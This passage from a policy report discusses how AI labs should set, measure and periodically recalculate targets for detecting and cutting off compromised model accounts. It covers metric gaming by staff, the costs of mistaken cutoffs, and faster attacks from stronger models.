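A team under pressure to meet a target can easily meet it by starting the clock at the alert instead of the first unauthorized request, staging obvious attacks in drills, or closing a case when the intruder's key stops working and ignoring their other accounts. A lab can reduce this by fixing definitions in advance and having outsiders choose and time some drills, but it can't remove the temptation entirely, particularly if managers' bonuses depend on the result.

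Averages can also hide failures. Suppose a lab notices eight of ten takeovers in five minutes and the other two after five hours. The mean is 64 minutes, which meets the 65-minute target, yet a three-hour attack would succeed in two cases out of ten. A target for the share of takeovers noticed within a set time would reveal this problem. An overall share could still hide a difference between day and night, and an intruder who learns when or where the lab is slowest will take advantage of it. The lab should therefore calculate the share separately for nights, weekends and each cloud partner.

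The most serious objection to fast response targets is that they lead to mistaken cutoffs. A lab could meet almost any target by cutting off every slightly unusual account, but thousands of false alarms a day would soon drive away its customers. Customers might also demand exemptions, which would leave the lab with less protection than before. The lab therefore needs a limit on the harm from mistaken cutoffs as well as a detection target, and should publish its results on both together.

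The harm from wrongly cutting off accounts depends on how quickly the lab restores them. If a lab wrongly cuts off 1,000 accounts a day and restores each one after ten minutes, customers lose about 167 hours of service a day. If restoring each account takes four hours, they lose 4,000 hours a day. A lab that can restore access quickly can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a company may hesitate to restrict a model for fear of losing business to less careful competitors. They recommend contracts that tell customers in advance when the company may restrict access. Such terms make a cutoff easier to defend but don't compensate customers for lost work, so a lab might also offer to pay customers it cuts off by mistake.

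Stronger models will shorten the time to harm, and the acceptable mean detection latency will fall proportionally faster. If a three-hour attack comes to take 90 minutes, the acceptable latency falls from 65 minutes to 26. If it comes to take 30 minutes, even instant detection would be too late. A lab should plan for this by automating its cutoff before it needs to.

### When to recalculate

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. That is too slow for response targets, because at the current pace the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in that time. A lab should recalculate:

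- before it releases a model or gives an existing one new tools or permissions
- within a week of any attack, anywhere, that was faster than the time to harm it assumed
- after any drill or incident in which the cutoff took longer than it assumed
- every three months in any case

The second trigger requires someone to read other companies' incident reports and use judgment, since some published times leave out the hours the intruder spent getting in. When in doubt, the lab should use the shorter time until it learns more.

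If the lab has not yet met the new target in drills, it should withhold the new model or permission from accounts it can't monitor closely enough. The lab can widen access once it has met the target in drills.
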